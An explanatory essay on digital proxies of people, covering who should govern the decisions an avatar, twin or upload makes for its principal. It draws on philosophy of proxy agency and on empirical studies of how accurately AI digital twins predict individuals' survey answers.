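# Digital proxies of people: who should govern the decisions an avatar or upload makes on someone's behalf

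## What digital proxies are and what governing them involves

A digital proxy is software that represents a particular person and acts in their place. Most proxies today are language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tuned or prompted to imitate one person. The person a proxy acts for is called its principal, the same word lawyers use for anyone who appoints an agent. Many of the problems with digital proxies are old problems with agents, complicated by the fact that a proxy sounds like its principal.

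The best-known examples of 2026 came from businesses. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of Circle, which issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar, built an AI version of himself on Claude to help with drafts. He gave it his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. According to The Star's *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, he liked the result enough to open it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can now try something out on the "Jeremy Allaire skill" before they bring it to him. The software imitates his manner and gives advice, but Allaire still makes the decisions.

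Lennybot does similar work for outsiders. Lenny Rachitsky hosts a podcast about product management and writes a newsletter with more than 1.2 million subscribers. He sends people who want his advice to Lennybot, a chatbot that has about 100 conversations a day. When the reporter called it about an imaginary peanut brittle company and named children as the target customers, it told her in a voice much like Rachitsky's that she was really selling to the parents. The advice is fairly opinionated, but a caller can ignore it, and it doesn't commit Rachitsky to anything.

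The AI "clone" of Sam Sidhu, chief executive of Customers Bank, did less than either, because it spoke but neither advised nor decided. On 24 April 2026 it addressed analysts for nearly half an hour on the bank's quarterly earnings call, and then the real Sidhu took questions, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. bank CEO lets AI clone take over investor call, surprising analysts* (2026) reported. Burleigh (2026), in *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone lead*, quotes him telling the analysts that the clone had delivered his prepared remarks. Sidhu called this a first for such calls, but Moneywise found an earlier case from May 2023, when a clone of the voice of PlayStudios' chief executive delivered half a call. The marketing chief of the storage company Wasabi likewise "presented" to a board meeting through a video of his avatar, which could not vote or take questions.

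Proxies that make decisions are rarer. Meta is developing an animated Mark Zuckerberg that could talk with employees and give them feedback, according to The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) distinguished this character from a "CEO agent" that handles tasks for Zuckerberg himself. In IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader*, the consultant Mark Thomas described a twin of himself that can make decisions up to a threshold, above which it must pass them to a human. Thomas spent five weeks building those guardrails, and he still thinks twins are not ready to deal directly with clients and employees.

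The clearest case of proxies with real power is *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a week-long classified market among 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each of them for under ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to haggle. Each agent used its person's answers as standing instructions to post listings, bargain and close deals without human approval. In the run that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the actual goods as their agents had agreed. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, each with a $100 budget from the company, and Anthropic said it does not think anyone should deploy agents this way in the real world.

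### Twins, authority and fidelity

A digital twin is an AI model built from one person's data to answer or act as that person would. Some authors call it a digital duplicate. Some twins act as proxies, but not all do, and not every proxy is a twin. The agents in Project Deal were proxies but hardly twins, because each worked from a short list of wants, and one bargained in the voice of an exasperated cowboy at its principal's request.

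A twin also doesn't have to be anyone's proxy. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinic that builds a model of Diego, a patient with depression and anxiety, from his therapy transcripts, prescriptions and sleep data. His care team tests treatment plans on the model before trying them on him. The model doesn't send messages or sign anything, but it still matters because the clinicians act on its predictions.

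Authority is the standing to make decisions that count as the principal's and that others must treat as such. Fidelity is how closely a proxy's choices match those the principal would make, which researchers can measure by comparing a twin's answers with the person's own. Fidelity does not confer authority. A fraudster imitating a chief executive could match every choice the real one would make and still have no authority. A proxy with authority can also lack fidelity. One agent in Project Deal had full power to close a deal, and it bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The Anthropic researchers found it uncanny that the agent had read his taste so accurately. Even if it had, he probably wouldn't have bought the same board twice, and fidelity depends more on matching the principal's choice than the taste behind it.

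Bonagiri and colleagues use "authority" in a more technical sense, for what a twin has permission to do. On their scale, a low-authority twin can only make suggestions, a medium-authority one can carry out bounded tasks such as booking appointments, and a high-authority one can spend money, disclose information or commit the person to something. Allaire's bot and Lennybot are at the bottom of that scale and the Project Deal agents are at the top. The scale is useful, but it describes only a setting in the software, and whether an act counts as the principal's also depends on the people the twin deals with. The Star reported that Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his AI double for student meetings and found that the students wanted to meet him instead. Those students could turn the double down, but an employee whose boss sends a bot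 to a meeting may not be free to refuse.

### Tools, predictors and uploads

The word "copy" causes a lot of confusion in this subject because it now refers to at least three different things, and the case for letting each of them make decisions is different. Delphi, the company whose software runs Lennybot, sells what it calls clones, which Fast Company's *Meet Delphi, an AI startup that lets experts turn themselves into chatbots* (2025) refers to as "digital minds". Delphi's co-founder Dara Ladjevardian (2024), in *What is a "Clone"?*, credits the name "clone" to a blog post about an imaginary economy with instant cloning, in which a copy of Google's chief executive makes decisions just as he would and copies of the US president talk with any voter. Those are copies of whole people, whereas a Delphi customer gets a chatbot that draws on the customer's content and instructions.

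One kind of proxy is a tool with no interests of its own. The principal is available to give it work and check what it did. If it does badly, the principal or whoever dealt with it can complain, and nobody needs to ask what the tool wanted. A purchase in Project Deal slightly tests the assumption that such a tool has no wants. A participant named Mikaela told her agent that it could buy itself a gift for under $5, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls, saying they were exactly the sort of thing it would want. That statement is poor evidence that the agent wanted anything, because Mikaela's instruction prompted it to express a want.

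A predictor is a model that people consult when the person it represents is unconscious, unreachable or dead. Its output is evidence about what the person would choose, and someone else has to decide what to do with that evidence. The start-up Sensay plans something close to this for companies, an AI version of a departing employee that stays on as a sort of consultant, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Whether an employer may keep such a model is a separate question. The same software can be a tool at one time and a predictor later. If Allaire fell into a coma and Circle's board asked his bot what he would do about a merger, the bot's code would be the same as before, but the only person who could tell the board that the bot was wrong about him would be absent.

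An upload, also called a whole brain emulation, is a running copy of a person's mind on a computer. Nobody has made one. The original is the biological person who was copied. Bonagiri and colleagues call a cognitive twin "a representation of a person, not the person". That is surely right for software that imitates someone's emails, but an upload might be a person. Theories of personal identity disagree about whether it would be the same person as the original, but even if it were a new person, it could have interests that its instructions might violate.

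Ladjevardian defines a clone as an entity "owned and controlled by the person it represents", and offers that as a protection against deepfakes, which are normally made without the person's consent. This definition is mostly reassuring for a chatbot, although Bonagiri and colleagues think ownership is the wrong frame even there. They would rather give the represented person enforceable rights to inspect, correct and delete the model. But if an upload is a person, owning it would be slavery, and a right to delete it would be a right to kill.

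### Four questions inside "who governs"

Governing a proxy involves several powers and responsibilities that different people can hold: setting its instructions, overruling or stopping it, settling disagreements between the proxy and the person it represents, and answering for any harm it does.

In Project Deal, Anthropic had more influence over the outcome by choosing the models than the principals had by instructing their agents. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on the prices its principal got or paid once the researchers had accounted for the higher asking prices of aggressive sellers. In two parallel runs, Anthropic gave each participant a 50% chance of being represented by a weaker Claude model. Across all four runs, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market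 where the median price was $12.

The power to overrule an agent is of little use to someone who doesn't know that anything is wrong. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, so those with the weaker agent had no visible reason to step in, even if the rules had let them. Commercial services do offer some controls. According to *Digital Identity Protection* (Ladjevardian, 2024), Delphi lets clone owners review conversations, decide who has access, and ask the company to delete their data. But owners review conversations after they happen, and they depend on the company to carry out the deletion.

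Being able to stop a proxy also doesn't make someone right about what should happen. A vendor, for example, can turn off a twin without having any claim to decide for its principal. The conflict is sharper in Diego's clinic because Diego is present and talking. He tells his therapist that bringing in his family would do harm, but the model predicts that it would help, and the therapist must choose which to follow.

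Bonagiri and colleagues illustrate harm with Maya, a hypothetical designer whose twin drafts her replies and attends her minor meetings. The twin commits her to deadlines she would have questioned. Her colleagues may blame Maya because the twin acted as her, while the platform points out that the model adapted to her data. Maya and the platform can each blame the other. The Anthropic researchers think the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not exist yet.

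Bonagiri and colleagues propose a framework that covers much of this. It grades a twin by its authority, its autonomy (how far it acts unprompted), who has access and control, who is accountable, and who can obtain or refuse such a twin. It has no separate heading for conflict between person and model, which is central to Diego's case, and this is a reason to keep the four questions separate.

### A proxy accepts a job

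Suppose a nurse, Ines, uses a commercial proxy to look for work. She tells it to accept any permanent hospital post within ten miles that pays more than $90,000. On Friday night it receives an offer that fits and accepts it in her name. On Saturday a friend who used to work on the ward tells Ines what the ward is like, and she no longer wants the job.

Ines set most of the instructions, but the vendor added a default that the proxy answers every offer within the hour, which is why nobody woke her. Ines or the vendor could have stopped the message before it went out. Now neither can, and only the hospital can undo the acceptance without a dispute. Ines is clearly the authority on whether she wants the job, but she may still be bound by the acceptance. That depends on whether her standing instruction gave the proxy authority to accept for her, and the hospital, which has sent the other candidates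 away, will argue that it did. Responsibility for the harm may fall differently. If the proxy reached $90,000 by counting overtime that Ines had meant to exclude, the vendor would need to explain why. If it followed her terms exactly, Ines seems more responsible for the cost of the hospital's wasted search.

The answers depend on the kind of copy. Suppose Ines is unconscious after an accident, the offer expires on Monday, and her brother asks a digital twin whether she would accept it. The twin predicts that she would. Her brother framed the question and will decide whether to reply, and Ines cannot overrule anyone. If he decides wrongly, he can hardly claim that the software made the decision.

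Suppose instead that an upload of Ines accepts the post, to do the hospital's paperwork from a server. It is then unclear whether Ines is even the principal. The upload may have taken the job for itself, in which case Ines has no more right to turn the job down than a sister would.

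## When a proxy's act counts as the person's own

Ines and the hospital disagree about what happened on Friday night. She took the job and then changed her mind if the message was her acceptance, but she never took it if the message was only text that a program sent under her name. People acted through others long before software could do it (some even married by proxy), and philosophers have worked out accounts of when one person's act counts as another's. Software is hard to fit into those accounts, mainly because the stand-ins they describe are people, who can take some of the blame.

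In *A Proxy Culture*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2015) says a proxy must both stand for something, which means representing it, and be able to stand in for it, which means acting in its place. A photograph of Ines stands for her but can't accept a job, and Floridi calls such a thing a sign. An agency nurse who covers Ines's shift stands in for her without representing her, so Floridi would call the nurse a surrogate. His own example of a surrogate is chicory coffee, which people drink in place of coffee although it doesn't refer to coffee. He calls signs and surrogates "degenerate" proxies, in the mathematical sense that a point is a degenerate sphere with a radius of zero.

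In *Avatars as Proxies* (2023), Paula Sweeney applied these conditions to avatars and concluded that something's acts count as a person's own only if it meets both. If you ask a stranger to keep your place in a queue and he insults the woman behind him, nobody can reasonably blame you for the insult, because he was standing in for you without representing you.

By this test, a memoji, a cartoon face that someone designs to look like themselves, is a sign. Dadbot, a chatbot that James Vlahos built from interviews with his father, who has since died, is also a sign. It can hold a conversation, but it draws on a fixed record, and Sweeney treats it as a very advanced picture of the man as he was. A video-game avatar is closer to a surrogate because it acts for the player inside the game. Josh's friends may even say he "is" his avatar, Wildcat, but they don't hold him responsible for Wildcat's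 killings as they would for his own. Sweeney expects this to change as games become more realistic and people begin to play them as themselves.

Sweeney's one clear case of a full proxy is what she calls an autonomous advanced avatar. It would keep learning from a living person's conversations and decisions, build a model of how that person behaves, and act on that model without direct instructions. In 2023 she thought an acceptable one was perhaps still some way off. The agents in Anthropic's market have since met both of Floridi's conditions after only a short interview with each employee. A proxy seems to need less resemblance to the person than Sweeney's list of avatars suggests.

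The categories are also unstable, because whether something stands in for a person depends partly on how other people treat it. Suppose Bill sends John to council meetings as his proxy, and after a few years the councillors come to think of John as a member in his own right. Even if John still votes exactly as Bill would, Sweeney thinks the link that made his votes Bill's has begun to fail. With software, it is more likely that people will start treating it as a proxy when nobody decided it should be one. The colleagues of Maya, the hypothetical designer, begin to treat her twin as Maya for routine purposes. This is why Bonagiri and colleagues would require a separate authorisation before such a twin moves from drafting emails to accepting contracts.

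### The epistemic gap

An ideal proxy, on Sweeney's account, hardly decides anything, because it only passes on a decision that the principal has made. Real proxies often have to act without knowing what the principal would want, which she calls an epistemic gap. Her argument against avatar proxies runs roughly as follows:

1. When an avatar is a full proxy, the principal is responsible for what it does within its mandate.
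2. The avatar will often face an epistemic gap.
3. Software has no reliable way to fill the gap.
4. So people who use avatar proxies will have to answer for acts that they would not have performed.

Her example is a proxy voter. You tell your proxy to vote for a particular candidate in a local council election, but the candidate pulls out of the race. Your proxy must then either abstain or choose someone else for you. A human proxy would probably reason from whatever else they knew about you. They might know that you liked the candidate because she opposed a new bypass, and that another candidate opposes it too, but also that you once called him a crook.

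Sweeney gives a medical example of the same kind of reasoning. A proxy knows that a patient wanted to donate her organs, and a hospital asks whether it may have her whole body for research. Her willingness to donate organs counts in favour, but she also wanted a traditional funeral, which counts against. The proxy could ask her friends and relatives, but then has to decide whether her recent conversation with one outweighs an older one with another. No rule settles how to weigh this evidence, and people use common sense as best they can.

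Sweeney also imagines that the candidate stays in the race but turns out, just before the vote, to be a fraud. This case is harder for software than the withdrawal, where the proxy can at least detect that its instructions no longer apply. Here the proxy can still follow its instructions exactly, even though doing so may be a mistake.

Sweeney argues that exact instructions won't solve the problem, because real situations are too fine-grained for anyone to foresee every eventuality and a useful avatar must be able to respond to the unforeseen. She is right that an avatar will eventually meet a situation its instructions don't cover, but how soon depends on the job. "If she withdraws, vote for her deputy, and if he withdraws too, abstain" would cover the first version of the voting case. Buying and selling among colleagues for a week also looks like a narrow job, but one of Anthropic's agents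 bought its principal a snowboard he already owned, a purchase he had presumably not thought to forbid.

The avatar could instead do nothing whenever it meets a gap. Sweeney objects that gaps are so common that this would make it nearly useless, and that people can be liable for failing to act. Both points are correct, but they don't rule out abstention as a default. A principal can decide in advance whether a wrong guess or a failure to act would be worse. If the proxy abstains in the council election, the principal loses one vote. Ines would have been much better off if her proxy had left the offer unanswered until Saturday, but someone whose only offer expires at midnight might prefer a proxy that guesses.

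The proxy could also ask the person. Mark Thomas built his twin to pass decisions above a threshold to a human, and Ines was only asleep, so her proxy could have asked her. Asking helps less in one of Sweeney's examples, where an overstretched executive sends avatars to several meetings because she can't attend to them all. If every avatar interrupts her with questions, she gains little by sending them.

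Sweeney's evidence that software can't fill the gap is the weakest part of her argument. She points to the troubled record of automated decision systems, such as the COMPAS tool that informed sentencing in American courts and the algorithms that some US states used to evaluate teachers. Those systems scored strangers, whereas a proxy has to predict one person, often from a great deal of that person's own writing. A language model can at least weigh the fact about the organs against the fact about the funeral. Researchers have to measure whether it weighs them as the patient would.

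However, her conclusion doesn't depend on software being especially bad at this. Every human proxy also sometimes guesses wrong and does things the principal would not have done. If avatars pose a special problem, it must be because of who takes the blame when the guess is wrong.

### The limits of a mandate

John goes to a council meeting to vote on Bill's behalf and picks a fight with another attendee. Sweeney attributes the vote and its consequences to Bill, but the fight only to John. Bill and John probably never discussed fighting, but everyone at the meeting knows the limits of John's mandate from the context and the long history of proxy voting.

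Now suppose Bill sends an avatar with his face and voice. It votes as he wished but insults another member during the debate. By the reasoning that applied to John, the insult isn't Bill's. But when John misbehaves, the councillors can see that he isn't Bill, whereas here they have watched Bill's face insult their colleague. They also have no settled practice for deciding whether Bill sent the avatar only to vote or also to speak for him, and Bill himself may not have thought about it.

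*Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) distinguishes an act under a general description from the specific way the proxy carries it out. Suppose a company tells its spokesperson to announce a new policy but doesn't give her the words, and she uses derogatory language. Announcing the policy is the company's act, but the specific wording may not be. Likewise, Bill may have taken part in the debate through his avatar without having insulted anyone. Garcia-Godinez also holds that principals can authorise only what they could legitimately do themselves, and that a proxy may appoint further proxies unless its mandate rules this out. The second rule could matter a good deal for software that delegates parts of a task to other software.

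The recipients also need to know about the arrangement. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, argues that a spokesperson can speak for a group only if the audience can recognise that she is acting in that role. Bonagiri and colleagues distinguish a message signed by Maya, a message labelled as coming from her twin, and a message that the twin drafted and Maya approved. If the twin sends a message on its own under Maya's signature and her colleagues think she wrote it, then on Ludwig's account the twin isn't acting as her proxy. Maya is still at fault, because she let them believe she wrote it. But her fault is misleading them about who was writing, which is different from making any promise the message contained.

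A bad proxy can also harm a principal's reputation through acts outside its mandate. Sweeney discusses *Custer's Revenge*, a video game in which the player's character rapes a Native American woman in a scene that the player doesn't control. Playing the game still reflects badly on the player, and she thinks this is because he chose to have such a character represent him. This seems right, but how badly it reflects on him depends on what he knew when he chose. Bill would deserve some damage to his reputation if he had picked an avatar known to be abusive, and little or none if he had no reason to expect the insult.

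### Blame and the duty to repair

The premise that principals are responsible for what their full proxies do within the mandate is open to doubt, partly because Sweeney uses responsibility to test whether something is a full proxy. She infers that game avatars are not full proxies, since we don't hold players responsible for what their avatars do. If that is the test, the premise is true by definition, and we still have to decide whether to treat any avatar as a full proxy.

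Garcia-Godinez also distinguishes two senses of "responsible": being to blame for a wrong and having a duty to compensate the people it harmed. If a seller and an estate agent sell a house with a defect that both knew or should have known about, both are to blame, because the seller authorised the sale and the agent carried it out. Either can escape blame with a good excuse, such as ignorance that wasn't their fault. The duty to compensate depends on whether the proxy stayed within the mandate. If so, the principal owes the third party for the damage. If not, the proxy owes the principal, although the principal may still be liable for poor supervision.

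An act can be someone's own without being something they meant to do, as in Ludwig's example of an investment manager. A client gives the manager power of attorney and tells her to use her best judgment. When she buys shares in a company, the client counts as having bought them. But he didn't buy those shares intentionally, and may never have heard of the company. He intentionally did only one thing, which was to have her handle his investments. In the same way, Ines may have accepted the post without choosing that ward.

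Sweeney says that a proxy arrangement establishes in advance who is responsible, so her problem differs from the familiar "responsibility gap", in which an AI system does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. In such a gap, according to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, usually no human controlled the event and no human could have predicted it. But naming Ines as the principal doesn't give her control or foresight that she otherwise lacked. If her proxy had accepted a post in another country because it bizarrely misread "ten miles", she might owe the employer an apology and perhaps some money, but it is hard to see what she would have done wrong.

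The best reply on Sweeney's behalf is that principals can predict that a proxy will make mistakes, even when they can't predict a particular one. Someone who lets a proxy hire and fire, knowing that it sometimes guesses wrong, can't claim to be surprised when it fires the wrong person. But this justifies blaming them only for running the risk. Another manager who gave the same proxy the same powers was just as reckless, even if it never fired the wrong person. So the blame should depend on how much power the principal handed over, how high the stakes were, and whether anyone was checking the proxy's decisions.

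Some proxy acts do fit Sweeney's stronger claim. In their introduction to a volume, Altner and Rachar say that its opening paper, by Grace Paterson, is about proxy acts for which the principal is as responsible as if she had performed them herself. The AI clone's delivery of Sam Sidhu's prepared remarks looks like such an act. If those remarks had misled the analysts, Sidhu would have been the one who misled them. He had settled in advance what the clone would say, so it had no epistemic gap to fill.

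When the software does have to fill a gap, it matters whether the software is an agent at all. Garcia-Godinez requires a proxy to be an autonomous agent that accepts its role. A dog can't be its owner's proxy because nobody can authorise a dog. The owner may have to pay if the dog bites someone, but the bite isn't the owner's act. If today's software is like the dog in this respect, then on his account it can't be a proxy in the full sense, and its principal has a duty to repair the damage even though the act isn't the principal's own. Such software also can't share the blame as an estate agent would. If it exceeds its mandate, it has no money to compensate anyone, and who should pay is largely a legal question.

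Sweeney argues that even if an avatar is more like an employee than a proxy, its principal is still responsible, because the legal doctrine of *respondeat superior* makes employers responsible for what their employees do. But Garcia-Godinez cites the same doctrine to argue that negligence remains the employee's own conduct and the employer only bears its costs. So Sweeney's argument supports a duty to repair, but the claim that the principal is morally to blame needs another argument.

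For most acts in which the software had to guess, then, people like Ines owe repair but deserve blame only for their own careless choices. Owing repair is still a real burden, and Sweeney is right that it could surprise people who think of an avatar as a convenience.

### Scapegoats

Sweeney warns that employers could use avatars to shift blame onto their employees. When an AI system does harm and no human is obviously to blame, the people it harmed tend to look for someone to punish, and they may turn to the head of the organisation. An employer could try to avoid that by giving the systems employees' names and faces. If a sales assistant's avatar promises a customer something absurd, the customer can be angry with the assistant, even though the assistant had no idea what the avatar would say.

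Bonagiri and colleagues have a related worry about "moral crumple zones", in which people take the blame for failures of automated systems that they didn't meaningfully control. The employee who takes the blame shields the company, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by taking the force of a crash.

On Sweeney's own account, though, the assistant might not be responsible. Sweeney says that a proxy relation rests on mutual consent, and an assistant who must license her face to keep her job has consented only in a weak sense. It is also doubtful that the avatar is her proxy, since the company wrote its instructions, profits from its sales and can switch it off. In Floridi's terms, the avatar stands for the assistant, whose face it uses, but stands in for the company, which is its principal.

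This wouldn't necessarily protect her. Customers see her face and hear her voice, and most will never learn who wrote the instructions. A record of who authorised each act would help her show that the promise wasn't hers, but only if someone other than her employer could inspect it.

### Twin agents

One remedy is to forbid software from committing people to things. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, describe a "twin agent" that would represent an absent colleague's knowledge, perspective and way of communicating, but should never impersonate them or commit actions on their behalf. They consider a twin agent to have failed if people mistake it for the real person. They don't advocate such agents, but they expect workplaces to adopt them because people with expertise are so often unavailable.

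This rule would have spared Ines a good deal of trouble. A twin agent could have told the hospital what she had said about pay and distance, and the hospital would have waited until Saturday for her answer. There would have been no acceptance in her name to undo. But under this rule, a proxy can't do the job Ines got one for. It can't accept an offer before it expires, cast a vote or close a sale.

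The rule also distinguishes speaking from acting, which is difficult to do at work. Suppose a colleague asks Maya's twin agent whether she would mind moving a deadline to Thursday, and it says she probably wouldn't. The colleague tells the client, and the client books a printer. The agent hasn't committed Maya to anything, but she will find it awkward to object on Friday. Ludwig's spokesperson also only speaks, yet she commits the group by doing so.

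Andersson and Elmqvist focus on the colleague's perspective. If the answer about Thursday sounds wrong, the agent may have an incomplete picture of Maya, the colleague may not know her view, or the language model may have made something up or said what the colleague wanted to hear. The colleague can't tell which explanation is right. They also call the colleague's ignorance an "epistemic gap", although Sweeney uses the term for what the proxy doesn't know. Their concern comes from design discussions for a simulated workspace, and they say it isn't an empirical finding.

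They also claim that colleagues can never learn when a twin agent is unreliable, because they have no independent access to what the real person thinks. That is too strong for an ordinary office, where a colleague can ask Maya when she comes back on Monday. They themselves suggest giving colleagues an easy way to send their doubts to the real person, which matters because doubting Maya's agent can feel like doubting Maya. They also suggest that the agent show whether it is relaying something she wrote or inferring what she would think, and link to the document when there is one. Proxies that do act could use both features as well.

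*Habermolt* (2026), a proposal for AI representatives in group deliberation, takes a less strict approach. A person writes their own input, an agent acts for them while they are away, and they can later inspect and correct what it said. The person gives up much less than they would with a twin agent, and the approach works well enough for remarks in an ongoing discussion. It would not have helped Ines, because the hospital had sent the other candidates away by the time she read the message.

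## How well digital twins predict the people they copy

Sweeney thinks software has no reliable way to work out what an absent person would want. Researchers have begun to test this by building digital twins of people who can answer the same questions themselves. The twins usually predict people's answers better than chance, but often do little better than a guess based on each person's age, sex, politics and a few similar facts.

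To build a twin, researchers collect what someone has said about themselves, usually in an interview or a long survey, and put it into a language model's prompt, the text the model reads before it responds. They then ask the model a new question and tell it to answer as that person would. Some teams also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on people's answers. Researchers test the twin on held-out questions, which the person has answered but whose answers they kept out of the prompt.

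### What 85% means

The best-known result comes from a Stanford study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each, on topics from their life stories to their views on policing. The participants then took a personality test, played economic games for money, and answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later, they repeated the test, games and survey questions.

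The twins chose the same answer as their person on 68.85% of the survey questions, while the people repeated their own earlier answers on 81.25%. The ratio of the two is 0.85, so Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reported that the twins matched people 85% as accurately as people matched themselves. That figure is relative to people's own consistency, and the twins were wrong on nearly a third of the questions.

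The ratio is a sensible way to judge a model, because nobody can expect it to predict answers that people don't give consistently, but it is less suitable for judging a proxy. If Ines says in May that she would work nights and in June that she wouldn't, she may have changed her mind, as she is entitled to, but a twin that answers in June that she would is wrong. A twin with a perfect ratio of 1 would still disagree with its principal on about a fifth of these questions.

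Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a ratio of 0.71, so the interview added useful information. But much of it was redundant, since the ratio was still 0.79 when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript.

The paper's later revision, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, reported survey accuracy of 60.4% using demographic facts alone, 69.4% using interviews, and 72.8% using interviews and surveys together. People agreed with themselves 79.5% of the time. A model fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. However, neither interviews nor surveys improved predictions of choices in the economic games, which had money at stake and were the part of the test most like a proxy's work.

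### The Columbia studies

The Stanford team used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have appeared in the language model's training data. Researchers at Columbia Business School wanted to test twins on unfamiliar questions. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), since published in Science Advances, reports on 19 studies, some new and some replications. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data. The studies involved 1,784 people and covered 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

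The twins came from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of people's answers to over 500 questions. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and classic experiments on biases, and took each person nearly two and a half hours. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read the answers.

Peng and colleagues define accuracy by how far the twin's answer is from the person's, so a near miss earns most of the credit:

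accuracy = 1 − (average gap between the twin's answer and the person's ÷ width of the scale)

If Ines answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by 1 out of a possible 6 and scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. This measure is more lenient than the Stanford one, which would count the answer as wrong, so even random answers score well. They averaged 0.629, compared with 0.748 for the full twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) also gives the study's scores for a model given only 14 demographic facts about the person and for one given no information about them. The last column below shows how much of the distance from random answers to perfect ones each method covers. For the full twins, this is (0.748 − 0.629) ÷ (1 − 0.629), or about 32%.

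| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Distance covered from random to perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0% |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 28% |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 31.5% |
| Full twin, with over 500 answers | 0.748 | 32% |

People from the same panel scored only 0.817 when they repeated an earlier set of tasks, so perfection is too strict a standard. Even with 0.817 as the standard, the twins cover only 63% of the distance, and the demographic model covers 62%. On this measure, adding hundreds of answers about a person's character and habits to 14 demographic facts barely improved the predictions.

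They added more on the study's other main measure, the correlation between twins' and people's answers. For each outcome, this measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that did. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the two sets of answers, and 0 would mean none. The average was 0.197, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people. That is low, but the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, and the average was higher than the demographic model's.

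To show how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't, Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A demographic model might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is wrong by one point, but the full twins put the two people in the right order. That would help a company decide which customers to send an advertisement to. It helps Ines much less. She needs her proxy to predict whether she would take the job, and it could get that wrong even if it correctly ranked her as keener than another nurse.

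### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues call today's twins "funhouse mirrors" and identify five ways in which they distort people. The most basic is insufficient individuation: a twin's answers stay too close to what the model would say about anyone. On a scale rescaled from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed on average by 0.175 from those of the same model with no personal information, and by 0.252 from those of the people they were supposed to copy. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

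The twins' answers were also stereotyped. They were only 0.132 away from the demographic model's, so a twin of a 60-year-old churchgoer mostly gave the answers the model predicts for 60-year-old churchgoers. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance, a pattern the researchers call representation bias. This is a problem for proxies, because people with unusual views could be harmed most if a proxy answers as a typical person would.

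The remaining distortions push answers in a particular direction. The researchers found that the twins had ideological biases. They expressed more trust in other people than their principals did, accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive. A proxy with these leanings might send Ines's CV to employers she would avoid. The twins were also hyper-rational, in that they knew facts their principals didn't and made fewer ordinary errors of judgment. In a new experiment, they didn't show the usual human tendency to keep a preselected option, but they showed it strongly in a famous published experiment, probably because the model had learned the result in training.

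A hyper-rational proxy that knows more about nurses' pay than Ines does might well get her a better salary, but it would no longer be predicting what she would do. Even a perfect prediction would not settle whether the proxy may overrule her.

People also seem to be poor at predicting how twins will go wrong. Peng and colleagues asked 68 respondents, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments. The effect in humans fell within the 95% confidence interval of the predictions in all five, but the effect in twins fell outside it in three. Principals can foresee that a proxy will sometimes err, which is part of the case for blaming them when it does, but this result suggests that they will often be wrong about the direction of the error.

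### Better models and better data

Peng and colleagues repeated the work with GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1. With its randomness setting at zero, GPT-4.1 reached a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752. Twins may still improve as language models do.

The survey data may limit how well the twins can predict. The researchers gave the same 500 answers to XGBoost, a standard statistical learning method, and also let it learn from other participants' real answers to each new question, which the twins never saw. Even with 650 participants to learn from, its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that answers to two hours of standard survey questions contain only limited information about what someone will do in a new situation. A larger sample might raise the correlation, because 650 people is a small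 number for a method that has to sort through hundreds of answers about each of them.

Kinzinger and Hartmann got much higher correlations, up to 0.590, and accuracy of up to 78.8% on the same kind of measure. They built twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for 41 years, and tested them on 183 held-out questions. They used three open-weight (downloadable) models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 4. The twins were more accurate when the model was given the person's raw questions and answers instead of a written summary of the person. Extra information helped less once the prompt held the most informative three-quarters of it.

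The easier test probably explains much of the difference. Its held-out questions came from the same panel as the information in the prompt, and a person's answers about work and family reveal a lot about their other answers on those subjects. Many of the Columbia outcomes, however, came from experiments unlike anything in the twins' data. If this is right, twins are best at predicting answers similar to those a person has already given, and worse at predicting responses to the unforeseen situations that produce epistemic gaps.

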